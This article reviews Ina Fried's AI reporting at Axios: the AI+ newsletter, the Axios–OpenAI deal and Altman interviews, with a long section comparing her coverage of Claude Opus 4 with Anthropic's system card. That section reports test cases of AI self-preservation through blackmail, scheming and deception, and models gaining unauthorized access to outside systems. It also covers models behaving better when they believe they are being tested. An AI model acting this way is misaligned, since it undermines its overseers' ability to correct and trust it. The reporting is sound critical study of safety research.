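# Ina Fried's reporting on AI at Axios

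## Ina Fried's career and the AI+ newsletter

Ina Fried is an American technology journalist and chief technology correspondent at Axios, a news company that publishes much of its work as short email newsletters. She joined Axios in 2017 and co-writes AI+, its weekday newsletter on artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, at Davos; reported on deceptive behavior in Claude Opus 4, an AI model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic; and examined what AI companies do with personal data.

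### From CNET to Axios

Fried covered other areas of technology for many years before reporting on AI. According to World Economic Forum's *Ina Turpen Fried*, she worked at two newspapers in Orange County, California, and at Bridge News, where she covered chips. She then spent a decade at the technology site CNET, writing about subjects including Microsoft and Apple; HBO Max's *Ina Fried* says she joined in May 2000. She later covered mobile technology and helped produce conferences on it at All Things Digital and then at Recode, where she was a senior editor.

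Axios hired Fried in January 2017, shortly before its technology newsletter began. She described her job as explaining in short form what the day's largest technology stories meant for readers (Roush, 2017, *Axios Media hires Ina Fried as chief tech correspondent*).

Axios sent out the first issue of that newsletter, Login, on March 13, 2017 (Axios, 2017). It opened with three points from Fried's interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and a link to the rest. In the full transcript, *Bill Gates on Trump, VR and his role at Microsoft*, none of Fried's emailed questions is about AI, and Gates mentions it in only two sentences. He called Microsoft's work in cloud computing and AI "really exciting", and he named AI, mixed reality and quantum computing among the "next frontiers".

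### Login becomes AI+

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the following summer Axios had decided to build its main technology newsletter around AI. In the last issue of Login, on July 14, 2023, Axios (2023) told subscribers that the newsletter would become AI+ the next Monday, and compared the changes it expected from AI to those brought by the smartphone or the internet. Axios also announced three regular features. Human Intelligence would be a series of interviews with people at the forefront of the field, Prompt would review new AI products, and Flash Point would cover where AI collides with politics, society and the economy. The newsletter would also continue to cover social media, new devices and the power of the large technology companies.

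Fried spent part of that issue looking back on six years of Login. She recalled the Gates interview as prescient about AI and pandemics, but noted that Gates had also promoted virtual and augmented reality, which had yet to live up to the hype. Her account slightly simplified the interview, in which Gates had also called virtual reality impractical for daily life. She added that Login had "spilled a lot of ink" over 5G, which had not changed much so far either. She wrote that she loved technology, but that writing about it meant "tempering that enthusiasm with an awareness of its pitfalls", such as its capacity to isolate people as well as connect them and to automate human biases.

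The first Prompt review, which Axios (2023) published two weeks later, illustrates that approach. Fried sent a bot from the transcription company Otter.ai to two internal meetings while she was busy elsewhere, and had it record her interview with the chief executive of Slack. It transcribed and summarized well. The news story it wrote from the interview at her request was decent, except that it said she worked for a different publication. She worried more about what happens to a workplace that records every meeting and mines the results, and about who would own a future bot that had learned to imitate her. She still concluded that the product could make her job easier.

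She has since come to see the stakes as higher. In the 2026 Masters of Scale podcast episode *We read the AI fine print, so you don't have to*, she called AI "the biggest change of our lifetime" and said it could bring huge benefits and harms. She described technology in general as "a mixed bag".

### Smart Brevity

AI+ follows Smart Brevity, the house style that Axios founders Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz set out in a 2022 book of that name. The University of Illinois' summary of the book, *Smart Brevity* (2023), gives the main rules. A headline has at most six words. The writer ranks the points by importance, cuts them to one or two if possible, and deletes whatever is not essential. Bold labels replace transition sentences. Right after the opening sentence, the writer explains "Why it matters" in two direct sentences.

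Axios HQ, the business that markets the format to other organizations, calls the labels "Axioms". Its *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension* reports that about a dozen are in use. The labels are based on the idea that readers want to know immediately what a text is about and whether it is relevant. Axios HQ's *Smart Brevity* cites an average reading time of 26 seconds in support, but this figure should be treated with caution because it comes from the vendor.

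The AI+ issue of October 2, 2026, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), used most of the common labels. In the lead story, policy reporter Maria Curi wrote about the influence of elite researchers inside AI companies. Fried contributed an interview with the head of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

| Label | What it introduces | Example from October 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
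| Why it matters | The reason to care | Fried: AI models rely on Wikipedia but give people less reason to visit it |
| Driving the news | The event or figure behind the story | Fried: Wikipedia's page views fell 8% in 2025 |
| Follow the money | Who pays whom | Fried: Wikimedia charges large commercial users for high-volume access to its data |
| What they're saying | Quotations and reactions | Fried: "We're not asking for charity," said Wikimedia's chief executive |
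| The big picture | The wider pattern | Curi: any deal the AI companies strike will also have to satisfy their top scientists |
| Behind the scenes | Background | Curi: many of the companies began as idealistic research labs |
| Zoom in | One case in detail | Curi: OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million gift to a pro-AI political group |
| Zoom out | Similar cases elsewhere | Curi: researchers also complicated Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon |
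| Yes, but | A fact that cuts against the story | Curi: OpenAI had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information |
| Reality check | A sobering qualification | Curi: executives were also adapting to a political backlash |
| The bottom line | A closing judgment | Curi: some researchers now shape the safety debate nearly as much as their chief executives |

Writers don't always follow the rules strictly. The lead item in the June 2, 2025, issue, about AI's effect on the web, has no "Why it matters" (Axios, 2025). It uses "State of play" for the current situation, "The intrigue" for a curious side development and "The other side" for the AI companies' efforts to pay publishers.

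Axios prints a word count at the top of each issue, and the length has barely changed. The issue Axios (2023) sent on July 19, in the first week of AI+, had 1,176 words. One from February 2025, in which Axios (2025) ran highlights of Fried's new interview with Gates, had 1,174, and the October 2026 issue had 1,250. Each issue includes several stories, links to other outlets' work, and a joke or curiosity at the end.

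That is enough for a new fact, its source, a quotation or two and an objection. The format suits a scoop or a short interview, and its "Yes, but" label gives objections a regular place. It leaves much less room to explain how a test worked, how often a result occurred or which conditions produced it, and the meaning of a finding about AI safety depends on those details. A link can supply them, as with the Gates transcript in 2017, but the linked story is often short as well. In March 2026, the five latest articles on Fried's author page, Axios' *Ina Fried*, had reading times of one or two minutes. "Why it matters" also requires the writer to claim that a story is important before presenting the evidence.

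In Axios' *Our secret sauce for better communication* (2022), VandeHei predicted that most journalists outside Axios would "probably hate" the book because it told them to stop meandering. Some had already objected to the format. When Axios used it for a whole newsletter about China in 2018, Columbia Journalism Review described the result as "a Wikipedia article in newsletter form for the ruling class".

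### Who covers AI at Axios

Other writers contribute to issues of AI+ that have Fried's name at the top. Fried and Madison Mills share the byline on the October 2026 issue, but Mills wrote the greeting, Curi the lead, Fried the second item, and Zachary Basu the third, on the Trump administration and the AI companies. Ryan Heath was Fried's partner on the newsletter when it began.

In 2026 Mills co-writes the newsletter and reports on the AI business. Curi covers regulators and the industry's dealings with them, and Axios' *Maria Curi* also lists her as the author of a separate newsletter, AI+Government. Allen and VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, write columns about AI and interview the heads of AI companies.

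Other outlets tend to cite all of this as "Axios", so readers can tell whose reporting it is only from the byline. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to an Axios story about an ideological divide among AI leaders over human control, and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. Mills (2026) reported the objection in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. According to Mills, Amodei opposed handing government over to AI but held mixed views on automating particular tasks such as driving or drug design, and accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human agency without changing their products. Fried did not write the article, although it concerns Anthropic, AI safety and Axios itself, all close to Fried's beat.

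### The deal with OpenAI

The last issue of Login also carried an item by Fried's colleague Sara Fischer on an agreement between the Associated Press and OpenAI. It was one of the first licensing deals in which an American news publisher let an AI company use its articles in return for money or technology. Axios signed its own licensing deal eighteen months later.

Under the three-year deal, which Axios (2025) reported on January 15, OpenAI pays for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama. OpenAI had not previously funded newsrooms as part of a publisher deal, although it already had nearly 20 media partners (OpenAI, 2025). Early in 2026, OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News* announced nine more newsletters, in Colorado, Arizona, Florida and Ohio, bringing the total to thirteen. Issie Lapowsky's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI*, published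 in Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026, gives the same total and is the fullest account of the arrangement.

In return, ChatGPT may answer users' questions with summaries and quotations from Axios stories, with credit and links. According to Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI may also train its models on Axios's free coverage, a term that Axios's January 2025 news story did not mention. OpenAI also has an interest in the supply of local reporting, since Americans send ChatGPT about a million prompts a week looking for local news.

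Axios and OpenAI have not disclosed how much OpenAI is paying Axios. VandeHei called the amount "significant" in Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), and Axios's chief operating officer later said that it covers the start-up costs of the new markets, including staff and technology. Neither company will say whether the contract stops Axios from suing OpenAI.

Axios also gets OpenAI's software. VandeHei (2025) wrote in *Axios, OpenAI go big in local* that the whole staff had access to the business version, and that Axios would use AI to produce, distribute and sell its journalism, "not to report stories". Individual reporters do use it as an aid. Fried said on the 2026 podcast that she had set up a ChatGPT project to track her series on AI companies, including OpenAI, and personal data. Axios wants other AI customers too. Peterson (2026), in *Axios preps new Axios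 Direct feeds for AI models, agents*, described a plan to earn new revenue by supplying news to AI systems.

AI+ printed a disclosure beneath its June 2025 story on AI and the web. It said that Axios and OpenAI had a licensing and technology agreement, and that OpenAI could use part of the Axios archive, was helping to pay for Axios' expansion into four cities, and was providing some AI tools. It ended: "Axios has editorial independence." Lapowsky found that Axios leaves the deal out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story is about media deals. The June 2025 piece fits that pattern, as does Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which mentioned the agreement in a list of similar ones.

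#### Critics and VandeHei's defense

Much of the criticism concerns the news industry more than AI coverage. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition representing more than 3,000 newsrooms, told Lapowsky that a direct partnership helps one publisher but doesn't address the "systemic problem" of payment. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal* warned that such agreements make publishers more dependent on technology companies and leave smaller outlets in a difficult position. Huntsville, which has no daily newspaper, is the only one of the four original cities that comes close to what researchers call a news desert.

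The secrecy matters more for Fried's beat. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* argued that the silence about lawsuits is more serious than the silence about money, because Axios may have given up a claim that other publishers are pursuing in court. An Axios employee told Lapowsky anonymously that the lack of transparency had made reporters uneasy. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wrote in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that newsrooms should tell readers when an AI company has paid for their AI tools and products, and should spend more on holding those companies to account. He trusts editors to keep their independence, but thinks larger sums make it more tempting to go easy on the donor.

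VandeHei defends the deal mostly on commercial grounds. He told Nieman Lab that the money was "purely additive", that nothing Axios does depends on OpenAI, and that the four newsrooms would continue if the funding stopped. He thinks local news is affordable if a publisher cuts every cost except the journalism, and that AI can take over much of the other work. That remains unproven, since Axios Local as a whole still loses money. Asked about conflicts of interest, he said the contract has no clause on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." He added that readers could judge for themselves whether the coverage was biased. His answer would be more convincing if Axios disclosed the deal in every story about OpenAI.

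No one has shown that the money changed Axios's coverage of AI. None of these critics names a story that Axios dropped or softened, and Lapowsky noted that it had kept reporting on ChatGPT's alleged role in teenage suicides and on OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk. In an October 2026 item on Wikimedia, Fried pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the foundation's publicly disclosed paying customers. Stories like these make outright suppression unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about which stories reporters choose to pursue or how hard they press. Answering that would require comparing Axios's OpenAI coverage before and after January 2025, or comparing it with coverage by outlets that have no such deal, and nobody appears to have published either comparison.

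## The 2025 report on deception by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, at its developer conference on May 22, 2025. The same day, the company published a system card, a report of about 120 pages on the model's tests and known risks. Fried's article about the results, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, appeared in Axios the next day and led that day's AI+.

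### Fried's article

Fried began by writing that Claude Opus 4 was attracting notice for its coding, but also for its ability to scheme, deceive people and try to blackmail them when facing shutdown. Her main example came from the system card. Anthropic had given the model access to fictional emails showing that the company was going to replace it and containing compromising information about an engineer. Fried wrote that the model tried on multiple occasions to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced, "although it did start with less drastic efforts".

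Her second example came from Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic had hired to test the model for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally.

Axios pressed Anthropic's executives about these findings at the conference. They acknowledged the behavior and said it justified further study, but insisted that the finished model was safe after the company's fixes. "I think we ended up in a really good spot," said Jan Leike, a former OpenAI employee who heads Anthropic's safety work. He added that as models improve, they also gain the capabilities they would need to deceive people, which made safety testing "very needed". In a separate session, chief executive Dario Amodei said that testing would no longer be enough once models became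 powerful enough to threaten humanity. Developers would then have to understand their models well enough to be certain that the models would never cause harm. Amodei said that current models were "not at that threshold yet".

### Comparison with the system card

Anthropic designed the shutdown test to bring out extreme behavior. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals and gave it only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

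Fried mentioned neither the instruction nor the restriction. Her phrase "less drastic efforts" hints at the model's preference, but it suggests that the model tried gentler methods before turning to blackmail. The newsletter version, Axios' *Anthropic's new model has a dark side* (2025), goes further and describes the model as having "repeatedly tried" blackmail, "escalating after more subtle efforts failed". Anthropic's description of the test includes no such escalation, and "subtle" is an odd word for an open plea.

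Fried also gave no figure for how often the blackmail occurred. Anthropic ran the scenario many times, and the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new model had different values. Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. These statements can both be true because 84% is the rate within a scenario built to provoke blackmail, not an estimate for ordinary use. Fried's phrase "on multiple occasions" understates how reliably the test produced blackmail, and without mention of the restriction, readers cannot tell how unusual the test was.

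Fried was right to specify that Apollo tested an early version of the model. She left out that this version had a serious fault, which Anthropic had not yet fixed. It was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Anthropic had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, although it did not think this was the sole cause. Most of Apollo's tests asked the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's results to the fault, but it still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

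Fried quoted Apollo's sentence about the snapshot's attempts to undermine its developers but left out the final clause, "though all these attempts would likely not have been effective in practice". Fried also didn't mention that Apollo believed the snapshot was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. These omissions make the finding sound worse than it was. Another omission favors Anthropic, which had no Apollo test results for the finished model and relied on its own similar tests to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That was a good reason to question the executives' assurance that the fixes had worked.

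The article is least accurate about the safety level. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Fried wrote that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it was classifying it as Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'". In fact, Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the Level 3 threshold, could not rule it out, and was applying the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Fortune (2025) reported on the same day as Fried that the step was proactive and that the model might still meet the Level 2 threshold. Fried correctly explained that Level 3 was largely about help with making weapons, so readers had no reason to think that the blackmail had triggered the classification.

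Fried's headline and "Why it matters" line present deception as a general ability of Claude Opus 4, but most of the evidence came from the early snapshot that Apollo tested. Anthropic found little sign of systematic deception in the finished model. When the model took extreme actions, it nearly always described them openly, and when testers told it to do something harmful without being noticed, it consistently failed to hide what it was doing. An automated check of reasoning text produced during training flagged deception in 0.15% of outputs, compared with 0.37% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it acknowledged that the model's written reasoning often left out information that had influenced its behavior. Still, the headline fits the early snapshot better than the released model.

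The article also omits the problem that Anthropic called the most concerning in its tests, the same willingness to obey harmful system prompts. Early versions of the model would help plan serious crimes if prompted to. Anthropic believed it had largely fixed this before release.

Fried had a little over 500 words, so she had to leave out much of this detail. She still reported that the emails were fictional, that Apollo had tested an early version and that Anthropic had made changes since. The short length explains why she did not discuss a missing dataset or the wording of Apollo's prompts. It is a weaker excuse for the other omissions, because she could have added "as a precaution" in three words and explained in one clause that the test left the model no other way to survive.

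### The objection in *Fortune*

Four days after Fried's article, Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, objected to the press coverage of the system card. Goldman, then an AI reporter at Fortune, praised Anthropic for publishing the results but worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less. She also worried that "fear-mongering headlines" would leave ordinary users wondering whether their chatbot was plotting against them, when the behavior came from tests that used fictional scenarios to expose problems. Goldman did not name Axios, but she quoted the phrase "ability to deceive" from the headlines, and Fried's headline includes it.

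The argument is plausible, but Goldman had little evidence for it. Her examples of companies disclosing less were OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April, and Google, which published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out in March. Both cases came before the headlines about Opus 4, so companies already had other reasons to withhold or delay such reports. The coverage also didn't stop Anthropic, which published a larger set of blackmail tests within a month. It is harder to know whether the coverage made Anthropic's competitors more cautious, because companies rarely announce what they have decided not to publish.

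Goldman asked for transparency with context, and Fried's article provides some of that context. It uses the words "scenario", "fictional" and "early version", and quotes Leike's view that such findings are a reason to test models thoroughly. But the context comes late. Neither the headline nor the first sentence mentions a test, and the phrase "during testing" first appears in the fourth paragraph, after the statement about "significantly higher risk". The newsletter's headline, about a "dark side", is even more alarming.

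The ending did little to correct the impression. Fried used the closing "Yes, but" to challenge Anthropic's reassurances by pointing out that AI companies cannot fully explain how their own models work. That was true and relevant, but a reader who had just learned about the blackmail also needed to know how contrived the test was.

### Fried's later coverage

In its next study, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in similar fictional scenarios, and models other than Claude also showed the behavior that Fried had reported in May. In one scenario, according to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

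Fried covered this study too, and Axios's afternoon newsletter summarized her report in *What AI is willing to do* (June 20, 2025). The summary is as alarming as the May article and picks out an even more extreme scenario, in which a worker's life was at stake. But it gives the context sooner. Its first sentence places the behavior in "test scenarios", and it quotes Anthropic's explanation that models acted this way "when these behaviors were necessary to pursue their goals". The summary overstates the findings when it calls models "increasingly" willing to do such things, because a single study of existing models is weak evidence of a trend.

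Fortune's report was similarly mixed. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, put the highest figure in the headline but said in the opening summary that the experiments were designed to leave the models few options. Anthropic stressed that the behavior had occurred in controlled simulations and that it had seen no evidence of it in real deployments.

Ten days later, Fried discussed Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings on the public radio program Here & Now. WBUR's listing, *Lying, cheating, stealing* (2025), has a lurid title but describes the incidents as occurring in "research trials".

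A year later, Fried introduced an issue of AI+ that led with another story about Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026) described how the company's new Fable 5 model had been available to the public for only a few days when an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off a scramble in the White House that ended in the model's removal. By then, AI+ was treating the power of Anthropic's models as a matter of national security. Fried's greeting at the top of the issue does not establish that she wrote the story.

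### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, the model might have picked it up from the rest of its training, or safety training might have had a gap where the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. They concluded that this gap was largely responsible.

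Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with little on using tools. The shutdown test asked the model to act by itself, with access to email. The researchers think that because the model had little training for such situations, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it had partly stopped acting as the character that safety training had given it.

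Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quoted Anthropic's reference to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The researchers were more tentative than the headline, writing that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. Their experiments provide more direct evidence of what reduces the behavior than of where it came from.

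The most obvious remedy, training a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

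Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, never resorting to blackmail. That is a large change from Opus 4, but a perfect score on a well-known test should be interpreted cautiously. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. The results for those later models are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios and they also did better on broader tests. However, they may still recognize the scenario, which has been public since 2025, and Anthropic found in its June 2025 study that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested.

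### Amodei's threshold since 2025

Amodei's remark that models were "not at that threshold yet" meant that they were not yet powerful enough to threaten humanity, so testing could still be sufficient. Anthropic's formal assessments have continued to support the claim that its models are not that powerful. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion.

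By May 2026 Anthropic was more openly doubtful about the second half. In its account of the blackmail, Anthropic wrote that models were still not capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic, but acknowledged that its methods could not rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from very low to low. A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet.

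Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk. They called their review "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and had to accept the company's right to veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

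Amodei's remark therefore still agrees with the outside assessment, but for a reason that weakens as models improve. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold is different from Amodei's, but models that can take over AI research could cause his to be reached sooner.

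## The 2024 interview with Sam Altman and coverage of the AI companies

Fried interviewed Sam Altman in Davos, Switzerland, on January 17, 2024, two months after OpenAI's board fired him as chief executive and reinstated him within days. They spoke at Axios House, Axios' venue alongside the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways* (2024) called the interview exclusive, but Altman also spoke to Bloomberg and at the Forum that week, and those remarks make some of his answers to Fried easier to judge. Axios (2024) also published a recap of the event. The chipmaker Qualcomm sponsored the event, and its chief executive had a paid segment on the program.

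Altman said that OpenAI's next big model would do "a lot, lot more" than existing ones, and that launching it, probably as GPT-5, was his top priority. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025.

Axios stated as fact that a debate over growth and safety had driven Altman's conflict with OpenAI's board, but the cause is disputed. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale, hired to review Altman's firing, had traced it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. Altman joked, "I learned something about board members," when Fried asked what he had learned in 2023, but the published interview includes no question about the cause of the conflict.

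### Answers that vary with the user

Fried asked whether future OpenAI products might answer a question differently in different countries, according to each country's values. "It'll be different for users with different values," Altman said, and he called the issue of countries "somewhat less important". He did not say how far a government could control the answers given to everyone in its territory.

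Altman named one limit, saying that it would be "well out of bounds" if a country wanted all gay people killed. But he added that other cultures might accept things he personally disagreed with, and that a company building tools had to be somewhat uncomfortable with some of their uses. He did not say where OpenAI would draw the line between those cases. He was similarly vague about OpenAI's decision to allow military use of its models. He said the company wanted to support the U.S. government and that there would be many things to "start slowly on", but Axios quoted no examples.

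By late 2025, AI companies were also competing publicly over political neutrality. A July executive order was meant to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government, but it was unclear how companies could comply. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A month later, Anthropic released a test of "evenhandedness", covered in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

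The test measures how consistently a model engages with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Anthropic has since reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's grading of its competitors deserves some suspicion, although it ranked two of them above Claude and published the method so that others could repeat the test. The results don't refute Altman's prediction, because a chatbot can be neutral by default and still adapt to a user who wants something else.

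### Election misinformation

More than 60 countries were due to hold elections in 2024, and OpenAI had just announced new measures against misinformation and abuse of its models. Altman told Fried that he was "nervous" about AI's effect on elections around the world. According to Quartz, however, he had told Bloomberg at Davos that he was not particularly worried about AI's impact on U.S. voters.

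Altman did not say how many people at OpenAI would work on election security. He rejected the idea that a large team would solve the problem and said he wanted to avoid "fighting the last war". Axios described him as defensive and pointed out that OpenAI had far fewer people working on election security than Meta or TikTok. The comparison is imperfect because those companies run the networks where misinformation spreads, while OpenAI makes tools that can produce it. Still, Altman offered no other measure of the company's effort.

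Research after the elections found less damage than many had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half the cases, and argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no good evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the U.S. presidential election, though the disinformation had inflamed political debate. These findings fit Altman's calmer remarks better than his nervous ones. Neither study tested whether OpenAI's safeguards made a difference, so the findings don't show that he was right about staffing.

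### Training on news articles

The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft three weeks before the interview, accusing them of using its articles without permission to develop ChatGPT. Altman defended the licensing deals OpenAI had signed with other publishers, including the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and said OpenAI didn't need Times content to build successful models. (Axios signed its own deal with OpenAI a year later.)

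Fried then asked whether Altman would oversee the creation of a model trained only on licensed and truly public-domain material. "I wish I had an easy yes or no answer," he said. Axios fairly described this as dodging the question.

Altman then told Fried that OpenAI could respect an opt-out from a publisher such as the Times, but that other sites had copied Times content all over the web without attribution, and OpenAI could not avoid training on those copies. Such an opt-out therefore covers a publisher's own website but not necessarily copies of its articles elsewhere. At Bloomberg House that week, Altman said more simply, "We do not want to train on the New York Times data", according to GigaLaw's *We Do Not Want to Train on The New York Times*. On January 18 he said that OpenAI didn't need the data and that resolving the lawsuit was not a priority, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

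The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI was still pending in December 2024, when Altman appeared at the newspaper's DealBook summit, as Fortune (2024) reported. By June 2025 the two sides were also fighting over privacy. The Times's lawyers had asked the court to make OpenAI keep users' ChatGPT logs, and Altman complained about it on stage at another Times event. PC Gamer quoted him objecting that the demand covered even chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete. Seventeen months after the Davos interview, the court had not decided whether training on the articles was legal.

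### Ilya Sutskever and Altman's other investments

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was on the board and voted to fire Altman. He lost his board seat when Altman returned, and had hardly appeared in public since. Altman told Fried that he had no update on whether Sutskever would come back to a senior role, and that he wasn't sure of "the exact status" of his employment. Axios called this surprising.

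Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In February 2025, Axios listed it among startups founded by former OpenAI executives and dedicated to building AI more powerful than humans.

Altman gave a firmer answer about his own commitments. He had investments in areas such as nuclear fusion and chips, and Axios wrote that many people wondered whether he was paying enough attention to a technology he said could destroy humanity. "OpenAI is what I am doing," he replied, and he called it a "misrepresentation" to say he was engaged in projects that didn't support the company. He said he still supported startups he had funded before joining. His reply covered how he spent his time but not what would happen if OpenAI did business with a company he partly owned, a question Fried's reporting returned to in 2026.

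### AI in science

Altman predicted that AI would "help vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery". He did not expect this in 2024, but said that "when it happens, it's a big, big deal." He gave no date and no way to measure the acceleration. The issue of AI+ that carried the interview also reported, in a separate item, that Google DeepMind had already used AI to identify 2.2 million possible new materials and to predict the shapes of proteins (Axios).

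In January 2026, Fried's colleague Ashley Gold reported on OpenAI's analysis of a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Weekly messages about advanced science had grown by nearly 47% during 2025, and about 1.3 million people a week were discussing such topics (Axios). These figures don't measure whether the conversations led to discoveries.

Axios also quoted Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, who said that the pace of adoption and the quality of the work suggested "science is entering a new acceleration phase". This is close to Altman's prediction, but the usage figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

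### Five articles from March 2026

Long interviews with chief executives are a small part of Fried's work. The five articles listed on her author page from March 17 to 24, 2026, give a better idea of her daily coverage. One was a scoop, two reported company announcements, one surveyed a fast-moving market, and one described a test she ran herself.

#### The scoop

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Fried reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion Energy, a fusion startup Altman had invested in. An unnamed source told her that OpenAI could get an initial 12.5% of Helion's production. The talks centered on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. Altman had stepped down as chair of Helion's board and recused himself from the discussions.

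If OpenAI's share of Helion's output were still 12.5% in 2030, Helion would have to produce 40 gigawatts in all, about as much as forty large nuclear reactors. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft was for 50 megawatts, a hundredth of what OpenAI wanted by 2030. Fried did not make these calculations, but she gave the Microsoft figure and noted that no private company had yet reached "scientific breakeven", a key step toward a fusion process that produces more energy than it consumes. She also wrote that many conditions still had to be met, including the choice of a site. The headline, which said that OpenAI "bets on" Helion, was too strong for an unfinished negotiation.

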